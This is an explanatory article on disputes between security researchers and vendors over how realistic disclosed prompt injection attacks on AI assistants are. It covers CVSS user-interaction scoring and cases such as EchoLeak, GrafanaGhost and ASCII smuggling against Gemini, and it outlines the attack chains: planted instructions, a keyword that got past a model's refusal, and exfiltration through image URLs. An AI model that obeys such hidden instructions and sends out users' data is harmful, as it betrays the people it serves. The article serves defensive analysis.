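# Disputes over whether disclosed prompt injection attacks are realistic

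## Prompt injection, public disclosure and what the two sides dispute

Prompt injection is text that an AI system reads and follows as an instruction although its operator or user did not intend it as one. The term dates from 2022, and the systems at issue run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Companies have since connected these models to mailboxes, document stores and web browsers, so an attack can now cause an assistant to send an email as well as give a bad answer. Security researchers demonstrate and publish such attacks, and vendors, the companies that make or run the products, often reply that the demonstrations bear little resemblance to anything customers will encounter.

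In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in content that the assistant reads for its user, such as an email, web page or log, and the user is the victim. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes the typical case, in which a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software joins the page's text to the user's request, and the model receives both as one input. The attacker can hide the text as white lettering on a white background or in non-printing characters, but an ordinary plain-text file also works. Microsoft says the technique is among the most common in the AI vulnerability reports it receives. Arguments about realism mostly concern the indirect form, because its victim did not choose to take part.

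### Why a model does not keep instructions and data apart

In SQL injection, an older attack similar to prompt injection, a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this fix doesn't work for LLMs. An LLM receives commands and data together as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and a candidate hides an instruction in his CV, the model receives that instruction in the same text as the recruiter's own.

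Developers try to mark which part is which, with delimiters around outside text and labels for who is speaking. These help, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), but they "do not create a hard security boundary". The experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggest a reason. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, which tell a model whether the user or some other party is speaking. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect the tag alone. The probes showed that the model represents writing style and tags in much the same way, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. A model can therefore give text on a web page a user's authority if it sounds like a user.

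Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer a proof that models of the present design cannot rule the attack out. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by the same rule whoever wrote the token, so the word "you" starts out identical in an operator's instructions and in a hostile email. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

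P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two sources produce identical distributions) to 1 (they never overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the observer still guesses wrong one time in twenty. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, since both sources use the same vocabulary. For the later stages of the computation, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, so the argument is weaker exactly where the model makes its decisions. They also exempt designs in which a separate program outside the model decides which tools may run. And a proof that perfect prevention is impossible cannot tell anyone whether a particular email will fool a particular product.

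Cleanly separating instructions from data would not prevent all harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do damage even when the model follows no planted instruction, for example by ending up in the details of a tool call.

Official bodies have accepted that no full fix is in sight. David C wrote for the NCSC in December 2025 that there is "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection was. He advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider doing without an LLM where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In May 2026, cyber agencies of Australia, the United States,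 Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which warns that AI agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them.

Vendors and researchers therefore agree on the general diagnosis, but a vendor can accept it and still reject a particular report. Microsoft, for example, regards a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, meaning exfiltration (moving private data to a place the attacker controls) or an action the user did not intend.

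### Five links from planted text to harm

OpenAI's post on Atlas contains a hypothetical attack simple enough to take apart:

1. Planted text: the attacker sends the victim an email containing an instruction to forward tax documents to an outside address.
2. The event that makes the assistant read it: the victim asks the assistant to review unread emails and summarise the key points.
3. The model obeying: the model treats the planted instruction as part of its task.
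4. A tool acting: the assistant uses its access to the mailbox to send the documents.
5. The harm: the attacker now holds the victim's tax documents.

The attacker never logs in to anything. The assistant does the sending, with the victim's permissions. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that an outsider manipulates into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

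A defender can stop an attack by breaking any one of its five links. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as sending an email, so an attentive user can stop them. Other ways of sending data out avoid that prompt. Microsoft describes attacks in which the assistant's reply includes an image whose web address contains the stolen data. The user's browser delivers the data by fetching the image automatically, whereas a link in the reply works only if the user clicks it. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an image attack of this kind, Microsoft blocked the exfiltration route deterministically, meaning that the block holds whatever the model writes, whereas training and filters only lower the odds that the model obeys injected instructions.

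### How a disclosure proceeds

Researchers who find such an attack usually begin with a proof of concept, a working demonstration run on their own accounts. They then customarily follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under Microsoft's policy, the finder reports privately to the vendor or an intermediary, and the vendor has a chance to produce a tested fix before anyone publishes the details. If attacks are already under way, the finder and vendor work towards an early public warning. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the US coordination centre CERT/CC, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix.

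According to *What to expect when reporting vulnerabilities to Microsoft*, the company's triage team takes up to two working days to check whether a report describes a vulnerability. Engineers then try to reproduce the attack and rate its severity, which takes from a few days to two weeks. Reports rated important or critical go to a product team for repair. Microsoft closes reports rated low or moderate, and those it judges to be "by design", without a fix. These cases appear as "Complete" in the researcher's portal, and Microsoft warns that this status does not mean the flaw has been fixed.

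A bug bounty is a vendor's programme that pays for vulnerability reports within a stated scope. At Microsoft, the bounty team reviews a case after its severity has been rated. According to BSA, a software industry body, programme terms typically require researchers to delay publication until the vendor has developed, tested and released a remedy.

Some flaws also receive a CVE, a public identifier for a recognised vulnerability, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, a common scoring system owned by the non-profit FIRST. The US National Vulnerability Database labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium and starts its high range at 7.0. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures "Severity, not Risk". FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector too, which lists the individual judgements behind the number. These include whether the attack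 depends on particular conditions and whether a user has to take part, according to the security firm Rapid7 (2023). A reader who distrusts a score can therefore see which judgement to contest.

In autumn 2026, Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, disclosed a way around Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing connections to reduce leaks through prompt injection. The weakness lay in how the application handled pop-up windows, as TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains, and OpenAI fixed it on its own servers. According to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026), the researchers reported the flaw privately, OpenAI told them on 18 September that it had removed the permissions behind the attack,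 and they confirmed in a retest that the method no longer worked.

### What a rating is worth to each side

A high rating can earn the researcher a bounty, and it brings public credit and leads other people to take the finding seriously. A low rating can mean no payment, no CVE and no fix. Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) openly presents rewards and recognition as incentives to report.

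Many researchers also work for firms with something to sell. Check Point sells security products. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a warning from Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the non-profit security project OWASP and works for Pillar Security. Fortune (2025) noted that Brave, which disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser Comet and later argued that all AI browsers are vulnerable, makes a competing browser.

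This interest gives more reason to question the label than the attack itself, which the vendor can rerun. The security firm Zenity presented a set of "zero-click" and "one-click" attacks in August 2025. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes one against Salesforce's Einstein assistant that began when a sales representative asked a routine question about recent cases. Salesforce confirmed that it had fixed the flaw, so the attack was real, but the fix doesn't settle whether "zero-click" was a fair description.

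Vendors have reasons to prefer a low rating. It spares them engineering work, a bounty and a damaging headline. It can also let them avoid firm technical restrictions, which make an assistant less useful and which Zenity claims vendors often loosen under competitive pressure. Scores affect customers too. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* records that the payment-card industry added CVSS to its security standard in 2007, which ties merchants' compliance to the scores of flaws in their systems. But if a vendor gives a flaw a low rating and closes the case without fixing it, it has little ground for asking the finder to stay quiet, and the attack may still work on the day of publication.

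### The four objections

Vendors' public replies return to four objections, and each attacks a different part of the chain.

The objection that "the user must cooperate" applies to the step that makes the assistant read the planted text, and also to the tool's action when the victim has to click or approve something. In the tax example the victim did ask for a summary, but people buy email assistants to get summaries. The objection is stronger when an attack requires a more specific request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked half the time in testing. In that test, the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the assistant to check every source about a new-employee process. OpenAI gives no success rate for plainer requests, which would be a better measure of the danger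 to ordinary users.

The objection that the setup is unusual mainly concerns the tool. The assistant must be able to read private data and send it somewhere, and many installations may lack one of those abilities. Fogel, in Poireault's report, cites the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, but warns that some attacks work with only two of the three. Zenity's attack on ChatGPT required the user to have linked an outside service such as Google Drive. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how many customers connect such services, which a demonstration on a researcher's own account cannot show.

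OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI", comparable to the phishing emails that trick people. On this view, the model obeys because someone deceived it, not because the software failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because companies can train people to spot scams but only OpenAI can repair its model. OpenAI also uses the analogy to argue that designers should expect an agent to be fooled at times and limit what it can then do, much as a company caps the refunds a customer-service clerk may grant.

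The objection "Nobody has exploited it" is about harm. Someone who raises it can accept that every earlier link held in the demonstration and still deny that any real attacker has hurt a real victim. Check Point's work is open to this objection because, as InfoCom notes, it documents no mass theft of actual conversations. Attempts outside demonstrations do exist, some of them crude. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, recounts two from the courts. Lawyers in Brazil put an instruction to the court's AI system into a petition, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings to sway any AI that read them. The court, which said it did not use AI to review filings, took away his right to file electronically.

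## Zero-click claims and how much the user has to do

The objection that the user must cooperate is hardest to judge when researchers call an attack "zero-click", meaning that it needs no action by the victim. The label exactly fits some older attacks, such as those that break into a phone when it processes a malicious message on arrival. An AI assistant, however, usually reads a malicious email or log because somebody asked it a question. Vendors tend to count that question as a user action, while researchers tend not to.

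Arguments about "user interaction" run together four quite different situations:

- No user act at all. Software starts the assistant, for example on a schedule or when an alarm goes off, and the assistant comes across the planted text while doing its job.
- An ordinary request. The user asks for something the assistant is sold to do, such as summarising unread mail, and it finds the planted text along the way. The user has neither seen the text nor mentioned it.
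- One click. The victim opens a link that the attacker supplied, and the attack needs nothing more from her.
- Repeated approval despite a warning. The assistant reports that it has found suspicious instructions, and the user tells it to carry on, perhaps more than once.

How well careful users can protect themselves depends on what the attack requires them to do. If an ordinary request triggers it, their only defence is to stop using the product. If they have to open a link, they can decline, though they may have no way to tell that the link is dangerous. If the product shows a warning first, users who read it know about the attack and can stop it by doing nothing. A vendor who says only that an attack "requires user interaction" could mean any of these.

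There is no clear line between ordinary and unusual requests. The attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI described depended on a detailed research request that few people would type on a normal day. An attacker who relies on a user's request has to wait for it and guess which questions will lead the assistant to the planted text. Calling the request ordinary is therefore a claim about how often users make it, which researchers can't measure in a demonstration where they play both attacker and victim.

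### The user-interaction values in CVSS

CVSS, the common severity score, has a metric for user interaction. In version 3.1, FIRST allows two values for it. "None" means that an attacker can exploit the flaw without interaction from any user. "Required" means that a user has to take some action first, for example when an attack works only while an administrator is installing an application. Scorers must leave user interaction out of the separate metric for attack complexity, so the score reflects it only through the choice between these two values.

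With only two values, an attack that needs the user to ask for a summary and one that needs the user to override three warnings can get the same label. Version 4.0 separates them by dividing Required into Passive and Active. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines Passive as limited interaction with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload that counts as involuntary and does not require the user to subvert any protection. Active covers "specific, conscious interactions" with the system and the payload, as well as anything the user does that actively defeats a protection.

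*CVSSv4 is coming*, from the security company Tenable, gives a routine login as an example of Passive user interaction and disabling an operating system's security feature as an example of Active. *All you need is exploit maturity*, from the security company Finite State, uses enabling macros in a document as its Active example and describes Passive as user activity that a savvy user could not spot and avoid. It adds that companies can reduce Active vulnerabilities through training and warnings. The distinction is useful here because the vendor's objection is persuasive only if the user had a real chance to refuse.

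The four situations fall on the two scales as follows.

| What the user does | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; software starts the assistant | None | None |
| Makes an ordinary request | Required on a literal reading, though some would argue for None | Passive |
| Opens one link | Required | Passive or Active, depending on what a careful person could notice |
| Approves repeatedly after a warning | Required | Active |

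Under CVSS 3.1, the disputed case is the one in which the user makes an ordinary request. FIRST says the User Interaction metric separates attacks that succeed "solely at the will of the attacker" from those in which another user, "or user-initiated process", must take part. An assistant answering a question is a process that a user initiated, so a literal reading gives a score of Required. The argument for None is that the victim does nothing with the attacker's material. The attacker only has to wait, because employees of a company that pays for an assistant will question it every day.

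Version 4.0 removes most of this disagreement. Its term "involuntary" can cover a question that somebody typed on purpose, just as it covers the deliberate login in Tenable's example, because the user intends to log in or get a summary but doesn't intend the contact with the payload. On this reading, Zenity's "zero-click" attack on Salesforce's Einstein, which began with a sales representative's routine question, would be Passive.

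A click on a link is harder to classify. The victim consciously acts on something the attacker supplied, which suggests Active. But if the link leads to a genuine, familiar address, even a careful person would see nothing wrong with it, and the interaction is Passive by Finite State's description.

### EchoLeak and the price of one judgement

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Copilot that begins with an email containing planted instructions. The employee who receives the email doesn't have to open it. When she later asks Copilot about her work, Copilot can retrieve the email as relevant material, follow the instructions and leak private data. Aim called the attack zero-click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers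 didn't have to install anything.

EchoLeak's score was 9.3, and the Critical band begins at 9.0. A natural set of values for an attack of this type produces exactly that number:

| Judgement | Value | Number in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
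| Scope | Changed | selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

"Scope: Changed" means that a flaw in one component damages another that a different security authority controls. Integrity means that data remain trustworthy and unaltered, and availability means that the service keeps running.

The first four numbers give the exploitability part of the score:

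Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three losses combine into an impact sub-score (ISS), which then goes into the impact formula for a changed scope:

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

The base score multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place:

Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which becomes 9.3

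If the analyst instead counts the employee's question as interaction, the user-interaction value falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the other inputs stay the same. Exploitability drops to 2.835, and the base score becomes 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) = 8.16, which rounds up to 8.2 and moves the flaw from Critical to High.

If the analyst keeps user interaction at None but decides that the scope is unchanged, the score also comes to 8.2, because the formula for an unchanged scope gives less weight to impact. If she makes both changes, the score is 7.1, which is still High. The dispute over user interaction therefore changes the score by about a point, which is not enough to make a serious flaw of this kind minor. The much less famous dispute over which security authority governs the stolen data has the same effect on the score.

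A score of 9.3 alone also does not show whether the scorer judged that the attack requires user interaction. An attack that requires interaction can still score 9.3 if the analyst rates the loss of integrity High, though that rating would be strange for an attack that mainly leaks data. Anyone citing a score to support a "zero-click" claim needs the published vector, particularly its entry for user interaction.

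A CVSS User Interaction value of None for EchoLeak would mean that the scorer treated the employee's question as part of Copilot's normal operation. It would not settle whether the attack was "zero-click", because a critic who reads FIRST's phrase "user-initiated process" literally could accept every technical fact about EchoLeak and still enter Required.

### Reprompt, a fix for an attack that needed a click

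In January 2026 the data-security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that required the victim to click one link. The link went to Copilot's genuine address and carried the attacker's text. When the page opened, Copilot treated that text as a request the user had typed, so it did not have to find the text in an email or a web page.

Microsoft fixed it, and evidently considered the behaviour behind the click its own to repair. It could instead have treated the attack as ordinary phishing and blamed the user for clicking. The decision to fix it fits the arithmetic above, since an attack with the EchoLeak values but with user interaction set to Required instead of None still scores 8.2.

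Microsoft fixed this attack even though it required a click, so a vendor can treat an attack that needs user involvement as a real flaw. One repair does not show that Microsoft would fix every one-click attack, or how severe it judged this one to be. Still, researchers who stretch the term "zero-click" to cover attacks with some user involvement may be taking a risk for little gain, because an accurately labelled one-click attack can get fixed, and the vendor can dispute a doubtful zero-click label as well as the flaw itself.

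### GrafanaGhost

Grafana is open-source software that companies use to monitor their systems. It gathers logs and measurements, often along with financial metrics and customer records, and its AI assistant answers questions about this data. On 7 April 2026 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, disclosed an attack on Grafana called GrafanaGhost. The dispute that followed is the most explicit so far about what a user has to do for an attack to work.

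CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* and SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* describe the chain in similar terms:

1. The attacker, who has no login, crafts a web address whose contents end up in an entry log that Grafana handles. Noma said it could imitate the address of any company using Grafana by guessing how the data was structured.
2. Planted instructions reach the assistant through this route. The model recognised Noma's early attempts and refused them, until the researchers found a keyword that made it treat the instructions as legitimate.
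3. The instructions direct the assistant to display an image from the attacker's server. Grafana had a check to stop images loading from outside, but the researchers wrote the address in a form that the check accepted as internal and the browser treated as external.
4. The request for the image carries the victim's data to the attacker.

Noma wrote, "Chaining these discoveries together, we achieved automatic data exfiltration with zero user interaction." It also said the theft happened entirely in the background and the victim would have no idea anything was wrong.

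This account describes every step of the attack in detail except the disputed one, the event that makes the assistant read the planted text. SecurityWeek wrote that the attack takes place when a user interacts with an entry log. According to Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*, the attack starts by itself as soon as the system processes the malicious instruction, but this doesn't explain why the system would process it. Some of the confusion comes from treating "no click on a malicious link" as "no interaction". The victim doesn't click a malicious link in either side's account, and the dispute is over what she asks the assistant to do.

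Joe McManus, chief information security officer at Grafana Labs, the company behind the software, replied the same day. He disputed both that the attack was zero-click and that it could run "silently, autonomously, or in the background". He said the user would have to "repeatedly instruct our AI assistant" to act on the text planted in the logs, even after the assistant had flagged it as malicious. He added that no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud, the company's hosted service, and that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw in the wild.

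According to daily.dev's *Grafana patches AI bug that could have leaked user data*, a summary of an article in the trade publication Dark Reading, Noma disputed this and insisted that the attack took fewer than two steps and ran without any warning visible to the user. The summary describes the trigger as normal use, such as browsing logs.

"Fewer than two steps" is a weaker claim than "zero user interaction" because it allows one step. If that step is an ordinary question about the logs, Noma's account fits Passive user interaction in CVSS 4.0. Grafana's account is plainly Active, because a user who continues after a warning is overriding a protection. CVSS 3.1 doesn't capture this difference, because a literal reading gives Required for both.

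The two accounts may describe different runs of the attack. Noma has acknowledged that the model refused its first attempts. A tester who left out the keyword or used an earlier version of the instructions might well have seen the assistant flag the text and wait for the user to insist, while a tester with the finished version might have seen no warning. Neither company has said publicly that this explains the difference, but if it does, both could have accurately reported what they saw.

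#### What the patch and the outside comments settle

Grafana Labs patched the component that displays images in the assistant's replies. SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026) reports that Grafana's team worked with Noma to validate the findings, and that Noma praised the cooperation. McManus said that there was "no reasonable way to trigger an exploit" but that the report had highlighted one issue, which the company quickly patched.

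These statements can both be true if the flaw Grafana validated was the faulty check on image addresses. A check that lets an outside address through is a defect however many times the user has to prompt the assistant, and it is easy to fix. The fix therefore confirms that the final stage of Noma's chain was real, but it does not show how many user steps came before it.

Bradley Smith, deputy chief information security officer at BeyondTrust, another security company, told SecurityWeek that exploitability "depends heavily on deployment specifics": whether a company has switched on the AI features, whether it restricts outgoing connections, and how it takes in outside data. He suggested in Hackread's report that the findings might be "mostly hype" for well-protected companies. A firewall that blocks the request to the attacker's server would stop the theft however many questions the user had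 typed. Smith's point therefore doesn't support McManus's account of the user's role, although both make the attack sound less alarming.

On the day of the disclosure, Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that indirect prompt injection of this kind needs "no credentials or user interaction". On 5 May, in *The Ghost in Your AI Stack* (2026), he noted Grafana's objection that a user had to instruct the assistant to act on the planted content, even after warnings, and wrote, "They are right about that." He cites no test or recording as the reason for the change. His concession carries some weight because his company benefits from alarm about such attacks, but it isn't independent confirmation.

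#### The recording that would decide it

A complete record of the attack on the unpatched version would resolve the factual part of the dispute. It would start from a new session, with the planted entry already in the logs, and it would contain:

- every message the user typed, word for word;
- everything the assistant displayed in reply, including any warning;
- the time at which the browser requested the image from the outside server.

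If the outgoing request follows the user's first ordinary question, such as what went wrong overnight, and no warning appears, then Noma's later account is correct and its original "zero" was an exaggeration, because the user had to take one routine action. If the request goes out only after the user has read a warning and told the assistant to continue, Grafana is correct. If the request goes out without anyone typing anything, the attack was zero-click in the strictest sense.

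A single recording would not be enough, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Hackread's report includes a video demonstration by Noma, but it shows one successful run, and other runs may have produced warnings. Ten or twenty runs with the same opening question, failures included, would show how often the assistant warned the user. Noma could publish such a set from its own tests, and Grafana Labs could publish the session in which it saw the repeated instructions. Either would be more informative than the statements the two companies have exchanged.

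#### How a demonstration became recorded harm

While the companies argued over the user's role, some accounts described the attack as if it had happened to real victims. Freestone (2026), in *GrafanaGhost*, wrote that the vulnerability "silently exfiltrated financial metrics, infrastructure telemetry, and customer records". But a few days earlier, Noma's researchers had said that the attack "was not observed as an active exploit in the wild", as Underhill (2026) reports in *GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*.

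The same thing happened in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry, *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026), classes the case as an "AI Incident" on the ground that the harm actually occurred. The monitor labels the summary and this reasoning as AI-generated and carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official views. The entry also repeats the claim that the attack worked without user interaction and omits Grafana's denial.

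No public evidence supports the finding of realised harm. Grafana Labs denies it, and Noma has not named a victim, although it has a commercial reason to do so. Grafana's assurance about leaked data covers only its hosted service, not companies that run the software themselves, but nothing public shows that any of them were harmed. Incident counts based on such a database will include this one, so it is worth tracing an entry back to the original disclosure before using it to show that an attack is realistic.

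#### Assistants that start without a user

McManus's defence depends on a person reading the assistant's warning and deciding what to do. Grafana's newer features reduce the need for that person. According to Help Net Security's *Grafana Assistant expands with AI agents for investigations, automation, and observability* (2026), the company made Investigations and Automations generally available in July. In October, Grafana Labs (2026) announced that Watchers, always-on agents that look for changes in a customer's data, were generally available. It also said that an investigation can start automatically from an alert or an incident, and that a critical finding by a Watcher can trigger one.

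With such features switched on, an attack can happen without any user action. An attacker who can write to a log might cause the errors that set off the alert. CVSS version 3.1 lets customers override the base score with values for their own installation, including one for user interaction, and FIRST accepts changes that raise the score as well as those that lower it. A company that lets alerts start its assistant could therefore set user interaction to None, even where the published score assumed that a user had to prompt it.

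An attack on an unattended assistant would still need a way to get the data out. GrafanaGhost relied on a browser displaying the assistant's reply, so with nobody logged in, the image request might not have been sent until someone opened the finished report. Grafana has since closed that route. No one has publicly shown the same theft working against the automatic investigations. If a researcher did, Grafana's April reply would not rebut the claim that the attack was "zero-click".

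## When an attack is called social engineering

A vendor can accept that the user did nothing unusual and still argue that the harm came from tricking a person rather than from a product defect. Social engineering means deceiving a person into helping an attacker, such as by persuading an employee to read out a password over the phone. Prompt injection manipulates the AI assistant that the person relies on. Some attacks do both, and the vendor's objection is much stronger when the attack requires a person to believe something false.

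Companies use the phrase in two senses. OpenAI uses it to mean that attackers deceive the model. In autumn 2025, Google rejected a report about its assistant Gemini as social engineering, meaning that the attack relied on deceiving users.

### The confused deputy

An assistant that forwards its user's documents on a stranger's instruction is a confused deputy, and older software can be one too. Suppose a printing service on a shared computer can open every file, and an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it. The service has permission to open the file, so it prints it. The employee hasn't broken into anything or deceived any person. Programmers can fix this by making the service check whether the person asking is allowed to open the file.

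An assistant connected to a mailbox is in a similar position, but the problem is harder to fix because a language model has no reliable way to tell its user's requests from a stranger's. The printing service can identify the account that sent each request. Microsoft (2026) says hidden text in email can lead to data exposure or unauthorised actions, depending on the assistant's permissions and safeguards.

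An attacker can exploit a user's trust in an assistant as well as the assistant's permissions. If planted text makes the assistant repeat a lie, the assistant opens no file and sends no message, and harm follows only if the user believes the lie. The term "confused deputy" fits this situation loosely at best. The disagreement between Google and the security company FireTail was mostly about this kind of attack.

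### FireTail's report on Gemini

FireTail sells monitoring for companies' AI systems. Its researcher Viktor Markopoulos tested whether well-known assistants would act on text that their users cannot see. The technique, ASCII smuggling, takes its name from ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. It uses a largely abandoned part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. As Microsoft explains, this part contains an invisible copy of the printable ASCII characters, called tag characters, at a fixed distance from the originals:

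hidden character = ordinary character + E0000

The numbers are hexadecimal, so capital A is 0041 and its invisible counterpart is E0041. In most fonts, a sentence written in these invisible characters doesn't show on the screen. But software that passes the raw text to a model passes the hidden sentence too, and some models process it as ordinary English.

In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni, describes sending calendar invitations containing invisible text. In one, the user saw the title "Meeting", while Gemini reported that the meeting was optional. He could also change the description, link and organiser that Gemini reported, and in one test he made Barack Obama the organiser. Gemini could read an invitation even if the recipient hadn't accepted it. In another demonstration, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw*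 (2025), an invisible instruction led Gemini to recommend a malicious site for buying a good phone at a discount.

FireTail also warned of a worse attack, and Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* quotes its claim that a hidden command in an email could make a connected assistant search the inbox for sensitive items and send out contact details. FireTail predicted this theft, whereas Markopoulos demonstrated the false meeting details and the shopping link.

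FireTail reported an ASCII smuggling attack on Gemini to Google on 18 September 2025, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* and BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. Google decided to take no action, saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. FireTail found that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable to the technique, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it.

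Some press coverage changed the details. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* described white text in font size zero, a different trick that a filter for invisible characters would not stop. TechRadar and Android Authority both reported that Google held the end user responsible, but they inferred this from a quotation that describes the type of attack and not who is responsible for stopping it.

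### The argument behind Google's reply

Google's quoted remarks are brief, but they fit an argument that can be set out in steps:

1. The attack does harm only if it deceives a person.
2. Deceiving people lies outside product security.
3. The attack therefore reveals no flaw in the product.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Google's remark that a fix would not help users is a separate point, because a vendor could admit a flaw and still think fixing it is pointless. Google reasoned similarly when it gave a low rating to an attack on Gemini's memory.

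#### Does the attack need a deceived person?

A user who asks Gemini to summarise an email believes that Gemini will tell her what the email contains. Google sells the product on that basis, and the attacker didn't have to persuade her of it. She also wrongly thinks the message contains only what she can see. One could call that deception, but her false belief comes from software that displays less than it sends to the model. When Google owns both the calendar and the assistant, it is in a much better position than she is to correct the mismatch.

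Once the summary has been produced, the premise fits FireTail's demonstrations well. A user who hears the wrong organiser's name is not harmed until she acts on it, perhaps by joining a call or opening a link. The same is true of the discounted phone.

The premise fails once the assistant can act. *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, gives a clear counterexample. Rehberger, who also reported the image attack on Microsoft, asked Google's coding agent, Jules, for a small change to a program and added invisible instructions to the request. Jules drew up a plan, the system approved it automatically, and Jules added a function that the visible text never mentioned and ran the code.

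Google could fairly answer that a developer who expanded the steps of the plan would have seen the extra function. Rehberger also says that models don't always treat invisible text as instructions. But the unwanted code ran without the developer having to believe anything Jules told him, so "only" in Google's reply is too strong for hidden text in general, though accurate for an assistant that can only talk.

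Other researchers have tried to answer the same objection in advance. Tenable wrote that two ways of planting text for Gemini needed "almost no social engineering". In one, an attacker leaves text in a log by sending a web request, without messaging anyone, and Gemini Cloud Assist later summarises the log. The other uses what Tenable calls browser trickery to place a search query in the victim's browsing history, and that trickery probably explains the "almost".

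#### Does the assistant make the lie more believable?

In July 2025, 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, published an attack on Gemini's email summaries. According to Tom's Hardware, the user only had to ask for a summary of an email that contained hidden instructions. In 0din's example, Gemini then told the user that their password was compromised and urged them to call a phone number. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing* reports that the warning looked "as if it came from Google itself".

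This attack does depend on deceiving the user into calling the number and giving up her password. But the same warning would have been less likely to work in a visible email, where a cautious reader would check the sender's address. Here the only apparent sender is Google's own assistant. The calendar attack goes further, because the organiser's name is what a cautious employee would check. She can still open the event and compare it with what Gemini said, but people often use an assistant to avoid opening things.

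FireTail's demonstrations don't show how much credibility the assistant adds. Few employees would believe that Barack Obama had organised their meeting, so this test shows only that Gemini will repeat a false organiser's name. A better experiment would give one group of people the false password warning as an ordinary email and another group the same warning in a Gemini summary, then count the calls from each group. If the numbers were similar, Google's dismissal would look reasonable. If far more people called after reading the summary, Gemini would be adding credibility that the attacker could not get from an email alone.

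#### Is deceiving people outside product security?

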